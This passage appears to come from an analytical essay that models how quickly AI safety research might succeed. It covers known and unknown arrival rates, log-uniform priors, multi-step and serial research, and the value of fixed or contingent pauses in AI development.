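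The spread of outcomes also matters when there is more than one launch. Suppose ten developers each launch a system in year ten, each launch has an average failure risk of 30%, and any one failure is fatal. Suppose also that the systems fail independently of one another at a given level of safety knowledge. If safety has improved smoothly, the chance that all ten launches go well is under 3%. If safety depends on one breakthrough that every developer can use, the chance is about 39%. This is roughly the chance that the breakthrough has arrived by year ten, because all ten launches are safe with it and at least one almost certainly fails without it.

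### When nobody knows the arrival rate

An average wait of 20 years is an assumption, and there may be little to base it on for a problem that nobody has solved. Cotton-Barratt proposed a method for problems whose difficulty people don't know even to within a factor of ten. He assumed that a problem stays completely unsolved until people have put in D resources, and is then completely solved. D is like the fixed stock of knowledge in the steady view, except that nobody knows its size.

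For a forecaster this ignorant, he suggested treating D as log-uniform, which means that each doubling is equally likely to contain it. If D could lie anywhere between x and y, the chance of success before spending reaches z is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Within that range, going from one million dollars to two therefore adds as much chance of success as going from two million to four. This is what he meant by logarithmic returns. If people have already spent z without success, they know that D is more than z. The chance of success from one more unit is then

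1 / [z × (ln y − ln z)]

Similarly, the chance of success before total spending reaches a larger amount z₂ is ln(z₂/z) / ln(y/z). Neither expression depends on the lower limit, x.

Cotton-Barratt assumed that luck plays little part, so that all the uncertainty concerns a fixed D. The arrival-rate model makes luck central, but it can include ignorance as well. Suppose a forecaster has an exponential prior on λ with a mean of 0.05. Low rates then seem most plausible, and high ones increasingly unlikely. The prior density is 20e^(−20λ), and the chance of t years of failure at any given rate is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two gives a curve proportional to e^(−(20+t)λ), which is another exponential distribution, with the mean

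expected rate after t years of failure = 1/(20 + t)

The chance that the breakthrough hasn't come by year t is 20/(20 + t), so the chance of success by year ten is 33%, not 39%. The expected rate is 0.033 after ten years of failure and 0.025 after twenty. The chance of success within 20 years is 50%, but the average wait is infinite because the forecaster can't rule out rates very close to zero.

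This result matches an alternative to the log-uniform prior that Cotton-Barratt mentioned, the Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very hard cases. Under it, the chance of success from an extra unit of resources is α/z, where z is the amount already spent and α sets the thickness of the tail. With α = 1 and z = 20 + t, this is the expected rate above. A forecaster with the exponential prior therefore starts in the same position as one with that Pareto prior who has already seen 20 years of failure.

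The next table puts these beliefs side by side. For the log-uniform rows, it measures difficulty in years of work at a constant pace.

| Belief about the problem | Success by year 10 | Success in the next 10 years, after 10 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate known to be 0.05 | 39% | 39% |
| Exponential prior with mean 0.05 | 33% | 25% |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 100 years | 50% | 30% |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 1,000 years | 33% | 15% |
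| Log-uniform, 1 to 10,000 years | 25% | 10% |

A forecaster who knows the rate learns nothing from a decade without the insight. Forecasters who are unsure of the rate all become more pessimistic, and those with a log-uniform prior over it roughly halve their estimates.

Growing budgets can offset this. In a follow-up post, Cotton-Barratt argued that a field containing many different problems should show roughly logarithmic returns, because people solve the cheapest problems first. If spending grows exponentially, such a field progresses at a constant pace. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found this pattern in 1978 by counting first-rate scientific discoveries. The number of new drugs that US regulators approve each year had also stayed roughly level while research budgets grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt expected the pattern to break in very young fields, where returns may be higher,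 and in nearly exhausted ones, where they may be lower.

The follow-up supports the steady view of safety to some extent. A field can progress smoothly even if every problem in it is all-or-nothing, much as EleutherAI expects individual research projects to average out into a trend. But averaging doesn't help if one problem matters far more than the rest. Cotton-Barratt warned in the first post that a single sub-question may account for nearly all of the difficulty, so that solving the others would help only a little. Solving safety problems at a steady rate would therefore be reassuring only if the crucial one were no harder than the others.

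### How far the answer depends on the prior

Readers may object that the log-uniform prior is arbitrary. One of Cotton-Barratt's readers raised a similar objection to the Pareto distribution, asking whether it described the difficulty of any known set of solved problems. Cotton-Barratt replied that he wasn't really defending it and pointed to earlier work by Fallenstein and Mennen, who had proposed the distribution for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI.

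The argument for this kind of prior is that someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem should have the same beliefs whether they measure it in months or centuries. Only a power law meets that condition, and the log-uniform distribution is the power law that gives every doubling equal weight. It can't hold over all possible difficulties, because infinitely many equally likely doublings would add up to more than 100%. A forecaster has to cut it off somewhere, and in the table, moving the upper limit from 100 years to 10,000 halves the chance of success by year ten.

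Cotton-Barratt suggested that someone deeply ignorant of a problem's difficulty should put no more than about 30% of the probability in any tenfold range. The range from 1 to 100 years fails this test, with 50% in each tenfold range, and the range from 1 to 1,000 years fails narrowly. Only the range from 1 to 10,000 years passes, with 25% in each. Anyone who prefers the more hopeful rows may be right, but they are claiming to know something about how hard the problem is and should be able to say what it is.

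Some conclusions don't depend on fine details of the prior. The lower limit stops mattering once a field has failed for a while. Both the log-uniform and Pareto formulas contain the factor 1/z, so under either, another year's work is much less likely to succeed in a field with a long record of failure than in a new one. And if two forecasters expect the same average arrival rate, the less certain one should always give a lower chance of success by a fixed date. This is because the chance of failure by year T, e^(−λT), rises more steeply as λ approaches zero, so a possible very low rate reduces the chance of success more than an equally likely high rate raises it. The earlier example with two possible rates, 0.09 and 0.01, gives a 34% chance of success by year ten, close to the 33% from the exponential prior and below the 39% for a known rate.

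What people actually know about the problem should override all of these priors. Cotton-Barratt gave the example of a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a long, predictable part. If a safety insight would need five years of routine engineering before anyone could use it, the chance of success in the first five years is zero, whatever the prior on the insight. If a slow method is sure to work, it puts an upper limit on the difficulty. He also noted that people can often see that a solution isn't close. Nobody expects an extra $100 to produce a fusion reactor today, though a Pareto distribution always allows some chance of immediate success.

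### A bad idea or a hard problem

A team that works on one approach for ten years without success may have chosen an approach that can't work, or the problem may be so hard that even a good approach takes decades. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a researcher who can't tell which. The researcher can think up a new approach at any time, at a cost, and divides a fixed amount of effort among the approaches thought up so far. Some approaches are flawed and never succeed, while work on a valid one produces a breakthrough at a random time, with a constant rate that is higher if the problem is easy than if it is hard.

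If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, failure on an approach lowers confidence only in that approach, following the same formula as q(t) above. The best plan is to give each approach a fixed amount of effort, then abandon it for good and start another if it hasn't worked. The researcher should persist longer if new ideas are hard to find, and give up sooner if valid approaches tend to succeed quickly.

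When the difficulty is unknown, failure on one approach changes the outlook for all the others. To take an illustrative case, let every approach have a 50% chance of being valid and let the problem be equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach takes 5 years on average if the problem is easy and 50 if it is hard. The researcher spends ten years on approach A without success, then ten on approach B, again without success. Wu's formulas give these figures:

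| | At the start | After 10 years on A | After 10 more years on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem is hard | 50% | 62% | 72% |
| Chance that A is valid | 50% | 32% | 36% |
| Chance of success per year from work on A | 5.5% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Chance of success per year from a new approach | 5.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |

Confidence in A rises during the second decade, although nobody is working on it. The failure of B suggests that the problem is hard, and if it is, ten fruitless years on A are weaker evidence against A. A is still slightly less likely to succeed soon than before, but the prospects of a new approach have worsened more, and thinking one up takes effort.

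For this reason, the researcher in Wu's model goes back to old ideas. The best plan is to work on the first approach up to a limit, bring the second up to the same limit, work on both together up to a higher limit, and only then think up a third. The limits keep rising as the list of approaches grows. A field that returns to an idea it had abandoned may therefore be responding sensibly to the failure of the alternatives, whereas in a model with known difficulty it would be making a mistake.

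Wu also finds that the researcher never stops thinking up new approaches, as long as even hard problems are solvable. After enough failure, the researcher becomes nearly certain that every approach so far is flawed, and failure on a flawed approach is no evidence of how hard the problem is. In the example above, someone who spent 200 years on A alone would again think the problem about equally likely to be easy or hard. A new approach would then look almost as promising as the first one did. If hard problems are unsolvable, however, only a limited number of approaches are worth trying.

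Even with unlimited time, a field can succeed only if at least one of the approaches it tries is valid. If each of n independent approaches has a probability v of being valid, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − (1 − v)^n. In his comments on Cotra's draft, Yudkowsky guessed that 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work especially well. If the same were true of safety ideas, a field that tried only ten would have a 40% chance of ever succeeding, and it would need about 45 to reach 90%. A field can therefore raise q by trying more kinds of idea.

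However, researchers may try too few approaches. In another version of the model, an investor pays for the work and gives the researcher a share of the reward for success, while only the researcher bears the effort of thinking up new approaches. Both want a breakthrough as soon as possible, but with a fixed share, the researcher spends too long on each approach and tries fewer than would be best for the two together.

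## The view that several insights must come in order

The reader who sided with Yudkowsky in 2021 expected a clean alignment method to need several insights. Some insights only become possible after others. For example, Einstein could not have written down general relativity before mathematicians worked out the geometry of curved spaces.

In a multi-step model, researchers must make k discoveries in a fixed order and cannot start looking for one until they have made the one before it. The danger stays the same until the last discovery, which removes it. In the earlier comparison, by contrast, each advance halves the risk.

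### The chance of finishing in time

Suppose the steps are equally hard. To keep the average total wait at 20 years, each step must take 20/k years on average, so its arrival rate is k/20. Now imagine that steps keep arriving at this rate forever, with no last one. The number that arrive by the danger date T follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting random events that happen at a constant average rate. If x = kT/20 is the average number, the chance that exactly j steps arrive is

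e^(−x) × x^j / j!

where j! means 1 × 2 × … × j. Researchers fail if fewer than k steps arrive. Adding up the chances of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k − 1 steps, and subtracting the total from 1, gives the chance of success:

P = 1 − e^(−x) × [1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

Statisticians call this the Erlang distribution. With k = 1, it reduces to the single-breakthrough formula.

With four steps and ten years, x is 2. The chance that no step arrives is 13.5%, and the chances of exactly one, two and three are 27.1%, 27.1% and 18.0%. These add up to an 85.7% chance of failure, which leaves a 14.3% chance of success.

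| Years from now | One step | Four steps | Sixteen steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2% | almost 0% |
| 10 | 39% | 14% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 45% | 22% | 4% |
| 20 | 63% | 57% | 53% |
| 30 | 78% | 85% | 97% |

Two forecasters can agree that a solution is 20 years away on average and still differ by a factor of nearly 50 on the chance of having it by year ten, if they disagree about how many steps it takes. More steps make a solution less likely by year ten but more likely by year 30. The sixteen-step case has the best chance by then, because good luck on some steps tends to offset bad luck on others.

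The fixed order makes a large difference. If researchers could look for the same four insights at the same time, each with an average wait of five years, they would have a 56% chance of finding all of them by year ten.

### From one breakthrough to a fixed stock

The standard deviation of the total wait, a measure of how far it typically differs from the average, is 20/√k years. It is 20 years for one step, 10 for four, 5 for sixteen and 2 for a hundred. As k grows, the total wait becomes almost certain to be close to 20 years. The model then behaves like the fixed-stock version of the steady view, in which a ten-year deadline means certain failure.

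The single breakthrough and the fixed stock are therefore two ends of one scale, and people who seem to disagree about whether safety progress is random may only disagree about k. The other steady version, in which the risk itself falls a little each year, isn't on this scale, because when sixteen steps must come in order, the first fifteen remove none of the danger.

Counting steps can also mislead if the steps differ in difficulty. Suppose one of four steps takes 17 years on average and the other three take a year each. The average total is still 20 years, but the chance of success by year ten is 33%, much closer to the one-step figure than to the 14% for four equal steps. Cotton-Barratt warns about this case, in which a single sub-question accounts for most of the difficulty.

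Each step is memoryless, but the whole sequence isn't, because finished steps stay finished. With four equal steps, the chance of completing the sequence in the second decade depends on how many steps researchers completed in the first:

| Steps completed by year 10 | Chance of finishing by year 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 86% |

Someone who knows only that the last step hasn't arrived should average over these cases, which gives a 49% chance of success in the next decade, compared with 14% in the first. Ten years without a solution didn't change the chance of success in the memoryless model, and lowered it when the arrival rate was unknown. Here they raise it, provided the number of steps and their rates are known. In practice, researchers may not agree on which past results count as steps.

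### Rising returns, then falling ones

A little extra time at the danger date helps only if researchers are exactly one step short by then. The gain per extra year is therefore the chance of being one step short multiplied by the arrival rate of the last step. If the danger date is early, researchers are probably still several steps short, and if it is late, they have probably finished.

| Danger date | Gain per extra year, one step | Four steps | Sixteen steps |
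|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 3.9 points | 1.2 points | almost 0 |
| Year 10 | 3.0 points | 3.6 points | 0.7 points |
| Year 15 | 2.4 points | 4.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Year 20 | 1.8 points | 3.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Year 30 | 1.1 points | 1.8 points | 1.2 points |

With one step, the gain from each year is largest at the start and then falls. With k steps (k > 1), it rises until year 20 × (k − 1)/k and then falls. The peak comes at year 15 for four steps and just before year 19 for sixteen.

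A small extension can therefore give a poor idea of what a large one would achieve. Moving the danger date from year 10 to year 12 adds about 6 percentage points to the chance of success with one step, 8 with four and 3 with sixteen. Moving it to year 20 adds about 24, 42 and 53 points. With sixteen steps, someone who judged the value of extra time by the first two years would think it nearly worthless.

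The same pattern affects researchers' incentives. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Chasing Contests*, model a race between two contestants with a fixed deadline. To win a prize, a contestant needs two breakthroughs, one after the other. Each breakthrough arrives at a constant rate while the contestant works, and work has a constant cost. One contestant, the leader, starts with the first breakthrough, while the other, the chaser, starts with none.

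In equilibrium, the chaser stops working if her first breakthrough hasn't come by some time before the deadline. If it has, she works to the end. The leader tends to procrastinate, and starts only when the deadline is close or when he has reason to fear the chaser. The chaser never gives up earlier if the organiser keeps her first breakthrough secret than if the organiser announces it, because an announcement can prompt the leader to start work.

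A lone researcher without a rival would also give up early. Suppose each breakthrough takes ten years on average, the deadline is ten years away and the prize is worth 50 years of research costs. With s years left, reaching the second stage is worth the prize minus the expected cost of a breakthrough, multiplied by the chance of getting one in time. The researcher should stop looking for the first breakthrough when

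1 − e^(−λs) = c / (λv − c)

where v is the prize and c is the yearly cost. Here the right-hand side is 25% and s is about 2.9 years, so the researcher gives up just after year seven. If the prize were worth 1,000 years of costs, the researcher would keep going until about five weeks before the deadline. Preventing a catastrophe is worth at least that much to society, but a researcher or funder who receives only a small part of the benefit might leave years too soon.

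Chen and Liu assume that the prize is attainable. They note that a first breakthrough can signal whether it is, as others have assumed in two-stage contests. In that case, a first breakthrough would raise q, the probability that a solution exists, as well as shorten the remaining wait.

### Hard steps

In the four-step case, each step takes five years on average and ten years are available. The mathematics becomes simpler if each step, even on its own, would probably take longer than the time available. This simpler case has a surprising consequence, which researchers first used to study the history of life on Earth.

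Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, calls an evolutionary step hard if it would eventually happen by chance but probably not in the time available. He compares it to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen. The chance in a dozen throws is about 24%.

If a hard step has rate λ, its chance of arriving by time T is about λT, so the chance that k independent steps all arrive is about the product of their rates multiplied by T^k. They also have to arrive in the right order. Since all k! orders are about equally likely, this leaves

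P ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₖ × T^k / k!

Carter describes the correction for requiring the steps to come in sequence as a factor of order one. The correction cancels out in a comparison of two deadlines, but with four steps it cuts the chance of success by a factor of 24.

Suppose safety needs three insights that take 50 years each on average. The exact chance of getting all three within ten years is 0.11%. Doubling the time to 20 years raises it to 0.79%, which is about seven times as high, compared with eight times under the approximation. The approximation fails when success is more likely. In the easier four-step case above, it predicts that going from 10 to 12 years will double the chance of success, but the chance rises by only about half.

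The surprising consequence concerns the rare cases in which every step arrives in time. A hard step is almost equally likely to arrive at any moment in the window, so the arrival times behave like k points dropped at random on a line. These points divide the line into k + 1 gaps of equal average length. On average, step number r arrives at

T × r / (k + 1)

When three hard steps are all completed within a ten-year window, they therefore come, on average, after 2.5, 5 and 7.5 years, with 2.5 years left over. These averages don't depend on the arrival rates. In the successful cases, a step that normally takes 1,000 years takes no longer than one that normally takes 50, although success is much rarer if the sequence includes the slower step.

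In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) illustrates this with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Only about one attempt in ten thousand succeeds. In the successful attempts, the first two locks take 0.0096 and 0.075 hours on average, close to their usual times. The third takes 0.20 hours, and the last two take 0.24 hours each, with another 0.24 hours left at the end. Someone who saw only these attempts couldn't tell that the fifth lock was ten times as hard as the fourth.

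Carter uses the time left over to estimate how many hard steps led to intelligent life. When scientists thought Earth would remain habitable for about another five billion years, roughly as long as it had already existed, the formula suggested one or two. A later estimate of one billion years raised the number to between four and eight. Watson (2008) extended the model to give a probability distribution for each step and reports a best guess of four.

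The evidence for evenly spaced steps in evolution is suggestive at best. Carter points out that each step's timing varies randomly by at least about as much as the average gap between steps, so uneven spacing wouldn't count strongly against the model. He also discusses the rival explanation that large animals appeared late because they had to wait for oxygen. If oxygen levels rose for purely physical reasons, this explanation alone could reduce the number of hard steps to zero, though he thinks living things probably caused the rise. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replies to more recent critics that without several hard steps, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the typical gap between major changes to match the time Earth has left.

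The mathematics is fairly robust. *New Hard Steps Results*, a blog post, reports that the statistician David Aldous extended it to steps whose yearly chance of success starts near zero and rises linearly, as it would if knowledge accumulated within each step. He also extended it to branching paths, in which several processes compete at each stage and the winner determines what comes next. Branching paths are closer to how research works than a single fixed sequence is, although Aldous warned against relying too heavily on simple models.

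Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, concludes that life's early appearance on Earth doesn't show that life starts easily. People can only exist on a planet where every necessary step succeeded, and on such planets even a very hard first step tends to come early.

Safety researchers are in a different position, because they don't know that they will succeed. For them, a first insight within two years is good evidence that it was fairly easy, since the chance of one arriving that soon is 33% if the average wait is 5 years but only 4% if the average wait is 50. Hanson's discount for an early arrival would apply only to historians looking back from a world that had solved the whole problem.

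Even so, an early success is weak evidence about the remaining steps, because each has its own arrival rate. If safety needs three insights that take 50 years each on average, and the first arrives after one year, the chance of finding the other two in the remaining nine years is 1.4%. That is about twelve times the original chance, but still very low. The early success would be more encouraging if the steps had a common difficulty, as the approaches in Wu's model do.

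### Work that needs calendar time

In the models so far, every step could in principle happen tomorrow, but some work needs serial time. Alignment researchers have debated a toy model of how this can affect a deadline.

In that model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 consist of independent five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, 1,800 people could finish them in ten, if only a tenth of them did the job correctly, and only half of the time. The other 100 researcher-years form four 25-year chunks that can be worked on in parallel but can't be sped up, so the whole programme takes at least 25 years.

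If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. Suppose a project completes all 900 years of parallel work at once, but also brings AGI two years closer. Only 24 years remain, so none of the four chunks can finish and the programme fails. Adding up researcher-years makes the project look very worthwhile, because it completes nine tenths of the work and loses two years. The model is a reply to researchers who defend work that speeds up AI on the grounds that it advances alignment even more.

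The argument for such long chunks is based on how theoretical research progresses. A field often grows up around slightly wrong concepts, and it may take a new generation, trained in those concepts but not attached to them, to find better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, an influx of talented researchers in the final five years won't be enough. Studying the behaviour of existing AI systems is much less serial, since many people can make observations at the same time.

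Economists have begun to add a similar limit to models of AI progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No matter how many engineers there are, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. Training runs and experiments also contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones. Adding more chips allows more experiments at once but doesn't shorten any of them, though faster chips would.

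The toy model has no randomness, but adding some is easy. Let d be the minimum duration, the serial time that a solution needs even with perfect luck, and suppose that it also needs an insight with arrival rate λ. Like the adoption lag considered earlier, the minimum duration leaves only T − d years for the random wait:

P = 1 − e^(−λ(T − d))

If T is less than d, the chance of success is zero. The table uses the shared danger date of year ten. Its middle column keeps λ at 0.05, so a longer minimum duration also lengthens the average total wait. The last column raises λ to keep that average at 20 years.

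| Minimum duration | Success by year 10, λ = 0.05 | Success by year 10, average total wait of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 39% | 39% |
| 2 years | 33% | 36% |
| 5 years | 22% | 28% |
| 8 years | 10% | 15% |
| 10 years | 0% | 0% |

Under the same formula, a project that brings the danger date forward from year ten to year nine must raise λ to make up for the lost year. With no minimum duration, an 11% increase is enough. With a minimum of five years, it takes 25%, and with a minimum of eight, λ must double. With a minimum of nine, no increase is enough. The toy model describes this last situation, but a project that brings the date forward by a year could still be worthwhile if the minimum is short. Whether extra researchers can raise λ by the required amount depends on how much of their work adds together.

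A minimum duration for each step reduces the chance of early success more when there are several steps. Suppose each of the four insights needs at least one year of work, followed by a random wait that averages four years. The average total is still 20 years, but the minimum work takes up four of the first ten years, leaving only six for the random waits. The chance of success by year ten falls from 14% to 7%.

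Critics of the toy model question whether safety needs a complete theory. Practical methods that work on systems up to roughly human level might be enough for a while, and those systems could then help extend the methods to more capable ones. This requires capability to grow slowly enough for the methods to stay ahead, and may also require agreements not to build systems that nobody yet knows how to align. If it works, the field faces a series of shorter problems, each with its own deadline, instead of a single 25-year problem.

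Another objection is that the examples of long serial work come mostly from mathematics and theoretical physics. Engineering is easier to divide, and critics point to how quickly technology advances in wartime. The reply is that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve. Once somebody works out a framework, many engineers could help build on it. If so, both sides could be right about different stages, and they disagree about how much theoretical work has to come first.

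It may also be hard to tell in advance which work is serial. If researchers learn which questions matter by trying many things at once, that parallel work could shorten the serial part or show that some of it is unnecessary. Trammell expects better tools to let more researchers work usefully at the same time, and says that hardly anyone has measured how quickly this happens. The minimum duration could therefore shrink while the work is under way. Capability research may also have serial steps, which would delay the danger date, although people who expect existing methods to lead to AGI think few of those steps remain.

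Some serial work may also be impossible to start today. Researchers studying the inner workings of neural networks found that the learned features of very small image classifiers made little sense, while those of larger ones were mostly understandable. If the crucial work can't start until more capable systems arrive in year s, the time available for the random wait is T − s − d. Speeding up AI progress before year s then brings s and T forward by the same amount and leaves the chance of success unchanged, while speeding it up after year s shortens the time for serial work by the full amount that T moves forward.

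## What delays and pauses are worth

The value of extra time depends on how safety research progresses. Suppose capability growth halts and then resumes at its old pace, pushing the danger date back from year 10. The table shows how many percentage points the delay adds to the chance of solving safety in time. A single breakthrough and four equal steps both take 20 years on average. In the last two columns, safety requires a fixed amount of knowledge, which researchers will acquire in either 20 or 10.5 years.

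| Length of delay | One breakthrough | Four steps | Fixed stock, 20 years | Fixed stock, 10.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| One year | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0 | 100 |
| Two years | 5.8 | 7.8 | 0 | 100 |
| Ten years | 23.9 | 42.4 | 100 | 100 |

With a single breakthrough, every delay helps, and short delays help almost in proportion to their length. With a fixed stock, a delay provides its full benefit once it covers the whole shortfall, and none before then. This difference matters less when the size of the shortfall is unknown. In the earlier example of a stock of unknown size, a two-week delay adds 0.1 points and a one-year delay adds 2.5, much as with a single breakthrough.

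OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. If every developer had stopped all capability work for that long, the gain in the shared case would have been 0.12 percentage points, or about one chance in 860. Pausing one kind of training at one company delays the danger date by less than two weeks, and perhaps not at all. The value of such a pause probably depends more on what the company does in the meantime, such as fixing its security, than on the delay.

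In September, Amodei called for developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing capability growth until safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed him. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. According to Gan, Amodei argues that slower growth could give safety work another year or two. In the shared case, that extra time adds 3 to 6 percentage points.

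If only people alive today count, the number of lives lost to such a delay is easy to bound. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing for himself, uses this figure in an essay on restraining AI development. Suppose safe AI would prevent all those deaths from its first day. A one-year delay would then lose 60 million lives in the 39% of cases where things would have gone well anyway, or about 24 million on average. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, lowering its probability by three percentage points would save about 240 million lives on average.

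### Waiting for a breakthrough instead of a date

A fixed pause ends on schedule even if nobody has solved the problem, and continues needlessly if somebody solves it early. A contingent pause avoids both mistakes because it lasts until the problem is solved. The simplified launch model from earlier shows how much this is worth.

With a 50% risk until the breakthrough comes, λ at 0.05 and m at 0.025, the best fixed pause, of 8.1 years, raises the chance of a good launch from 50% to 54%. Waiting for the breakthrough raises it to two thirds:

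W = λ / (λ + m) = 0.05 / 0.075 = 0.67

People could also wait for the breakthrough up to some limit of L years, then launch without it. The chance that neither event has happened by then is E = e^(−(λ + m)L). If s is the chance that a launch without a breakthrough goes well, the overall chance of a good launch is

W × (1 − E) + s × E

| Years | Launch on that date whatever happens | Launch at the breakthrough, or on that date without one |
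|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 51.1% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 53.9% | 55.2% |
| 10 | 54.3% | 58.8% |
| 20 | 49.5% | 62.9% |
| 40 | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| No limit | never launch | 66.7% |

The formula is a weighted average of W and s, and a longer limit shifts weight from s to W. Extending the limit therefore always helps if W is larger than s, while any waiting does harm if s is larger. If the arrival rate is known and constant, people should either wait for as long as the breakthrough takes or not wait at all.

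As before, waiting is better if the launch risk exceeds m/(λ + m), or one third. But the wait lasts 13 years on average and has about a one in ten chance of lasting more than 30. A government's agreement to pause for a year or two does not commit it to waiting that long.

Waiting for safety work to finish has a larger advantage over a fixed pause if safety needs four steps in order. A planner who waits for all four, each with an arrival rate of 0.2, has a 62% chance of a good launch. No fixed pause beats launching at once. A 20-year pause, about the best of the long ones, gives a 47.5% chance, because people bear the losses from the whole wait and still often launch before the last step. A planner who can see the steps also has more reason to continue after each one, because the chance of a good launch rises from 62% to 70% after the first step, 79% after the second and 89% after the third.

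### When to give up

The case for waiting indefinitely assumes that the arrival rate is known. Under the exponential prior used earlier, the expected rate after t years without success is 1/(20 + t), so the search looks less promising the longer it fails. At some point, accepting the risk becomes better than continuing to wait.

Consider waiting for one more short period. If the breakthrough comes, the chance of a good launch rises from s to 1, a gain of 1 − s. If the loss comes, the chance falls from s to zero. The two balance when

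expected arrival rate × (1 − s) = m × s

With s at one half, this means the expected rate equals m. Setting 1/(20 + t) equal to 0.025 gives t = 20, so people should give up waiting after 20 years. Waiting never becomes worthwhile again, because the expected rate only falls after that.

This policy gives a 57% chance of a good launch. Waiting without limit gives 54%, and the best fixed pause, now only 5.6 years long, gives 53%. Uncertainty about the rate therefore removes more than half of the contingent pause's advantage over an immediate launch. The launch in year 20 is no safer than one at the start, but people accept the 50% risk they refused earlier because they have less hope of avoiding it.

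The give-up date depends heavily on m and s. Carlsmith uses a background death rate of 0.75% a year for individuals and a 0.1% yearly chance that civilisation suffers an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. The 0.75% is the current death rate across all ages, so it suits a short delay. Over a long delay, people age and their death rate rises, so an average of 40 years left to live corresponds to 2.5% a year. The table gives the number of years to wait before giving up.

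| Chance that a launch without a breakthrough goes well | m = 2.5% | m = 0.75% | m = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 380 | 2,980 |
| 50% | 20 | 113 | 980 |
| 75% | 0 | 24 | 313 |

A figure like 980 years means only that, on these assumptions, the search for a safety breakthrough would hardly ever look hopeless enough to justify the risk of launching. Nobody should plan a pause that long.

If a solution might not exist, there is also a point at which to give up waiting for it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a breakthrough is possible, and that if it is, it arrives at a known rate of 0.05 a year. After about 28 years without one, the chance that it is possible has fallen to 50%. The expected rate is then 0.025 a year, which only matches the 2.5% loss rate, so people who use that loss rate should stop waiting.

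### False breakthroughs

A contingent pause also requires people to recognise a breakthrough when it happens. Suppose the false breakthroughs described earlier arrive at a rate of f a year, and the first announcement of either kind triggers a launch. The chance of a good launch is then

(λ + f × s) / (λ + f + m)

| False breakthroughs per year | Chance that the first announcement is real | Chance of a good launch |
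|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 66.7% |
| 0.01 | 83% | 64.7% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 60.0% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 54.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 51.2% |

When false breakthroughs occur at a rate of 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average, a contingent pause is hardly better than the best fixed one. Most of these contingent pauses end early, after an average of under four years, with a launch that is no safer than before.

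Careful checking recovers much of the loss. If a test takes a year and catches nine out of ten false breakthroughs, the chance of a good launch rises from 54.5% to about 62%. But a test can be too strict. If it stops every false breakthrough but permanently rejects half of the real ones, the effective arrival rate falls to 0.025, and waiting gives the same 50% chance as launching at once.

Carlsmith has a related worry about advocates who would lift restraint only after a formal proof of safety or a near-complete consensus. He thinks people should keep comparing the risk that another period of delay removes with the risk it adds. He also objects to the view that, whatever the rate of safety progress, restraint is worthwhile even when the risk from misaligned AI is 1% or less. His objection holds in the model when m is 0.1% and λ is 0.05, because waiting is then worthwhile only if the risk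 of launching exceeds about 2%.

### Early pauses and late ones

If safety research gets easier as AI improves, the arrival rate will rise. Suppose it doubles every year until the danger date. Adding up the rate over the ten years gives the total amount of search:

λ₀ × (2¹⁰ − 1) / ln 2 ≈ 1,476 × λ₀

where λ₀ is the rate at the start. If a pause freezes AI capability and the arrival rate with it, a one-year pause at the start adds only λ₀ to this total. A one-year pause at the end adds 1,024 × λ₀. The table sets λ₀ so that the chance of success without a pause is still 39%.

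| One-year pause begins in | Extra search | Chance of success by the new danger date |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0 | 39.3% |
| Year 0 | 0.07% | 39.4% |
| Year 5 | 2.2% | 40.0% |
| Year 8 | 17% | 44.4% |
| Year 9 | 35% | 49.0% |
| Year 10 | 69% | 57.1% |

If the arrival rate keeps doubling during the pause, the timing of the pause no longer matters. Whichever year it falls in, researchers get eleven years of growth, which roughly doubles the total search and raises the chance of success to 63%. The case for a late pause therefore depends on why the rate is rising. A pause stops AI from becoming more capable, but the field can still hire and train people and develop its ideas. The rate probably depends on both AI capabilities and the field's own growth.

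A late pause also requires people to know the danger date. In the table, pausing a year too early loses about half the extra search, while pausing a year too late loses all of it. People who are unsure of the date should therefore lean towards pausing early.

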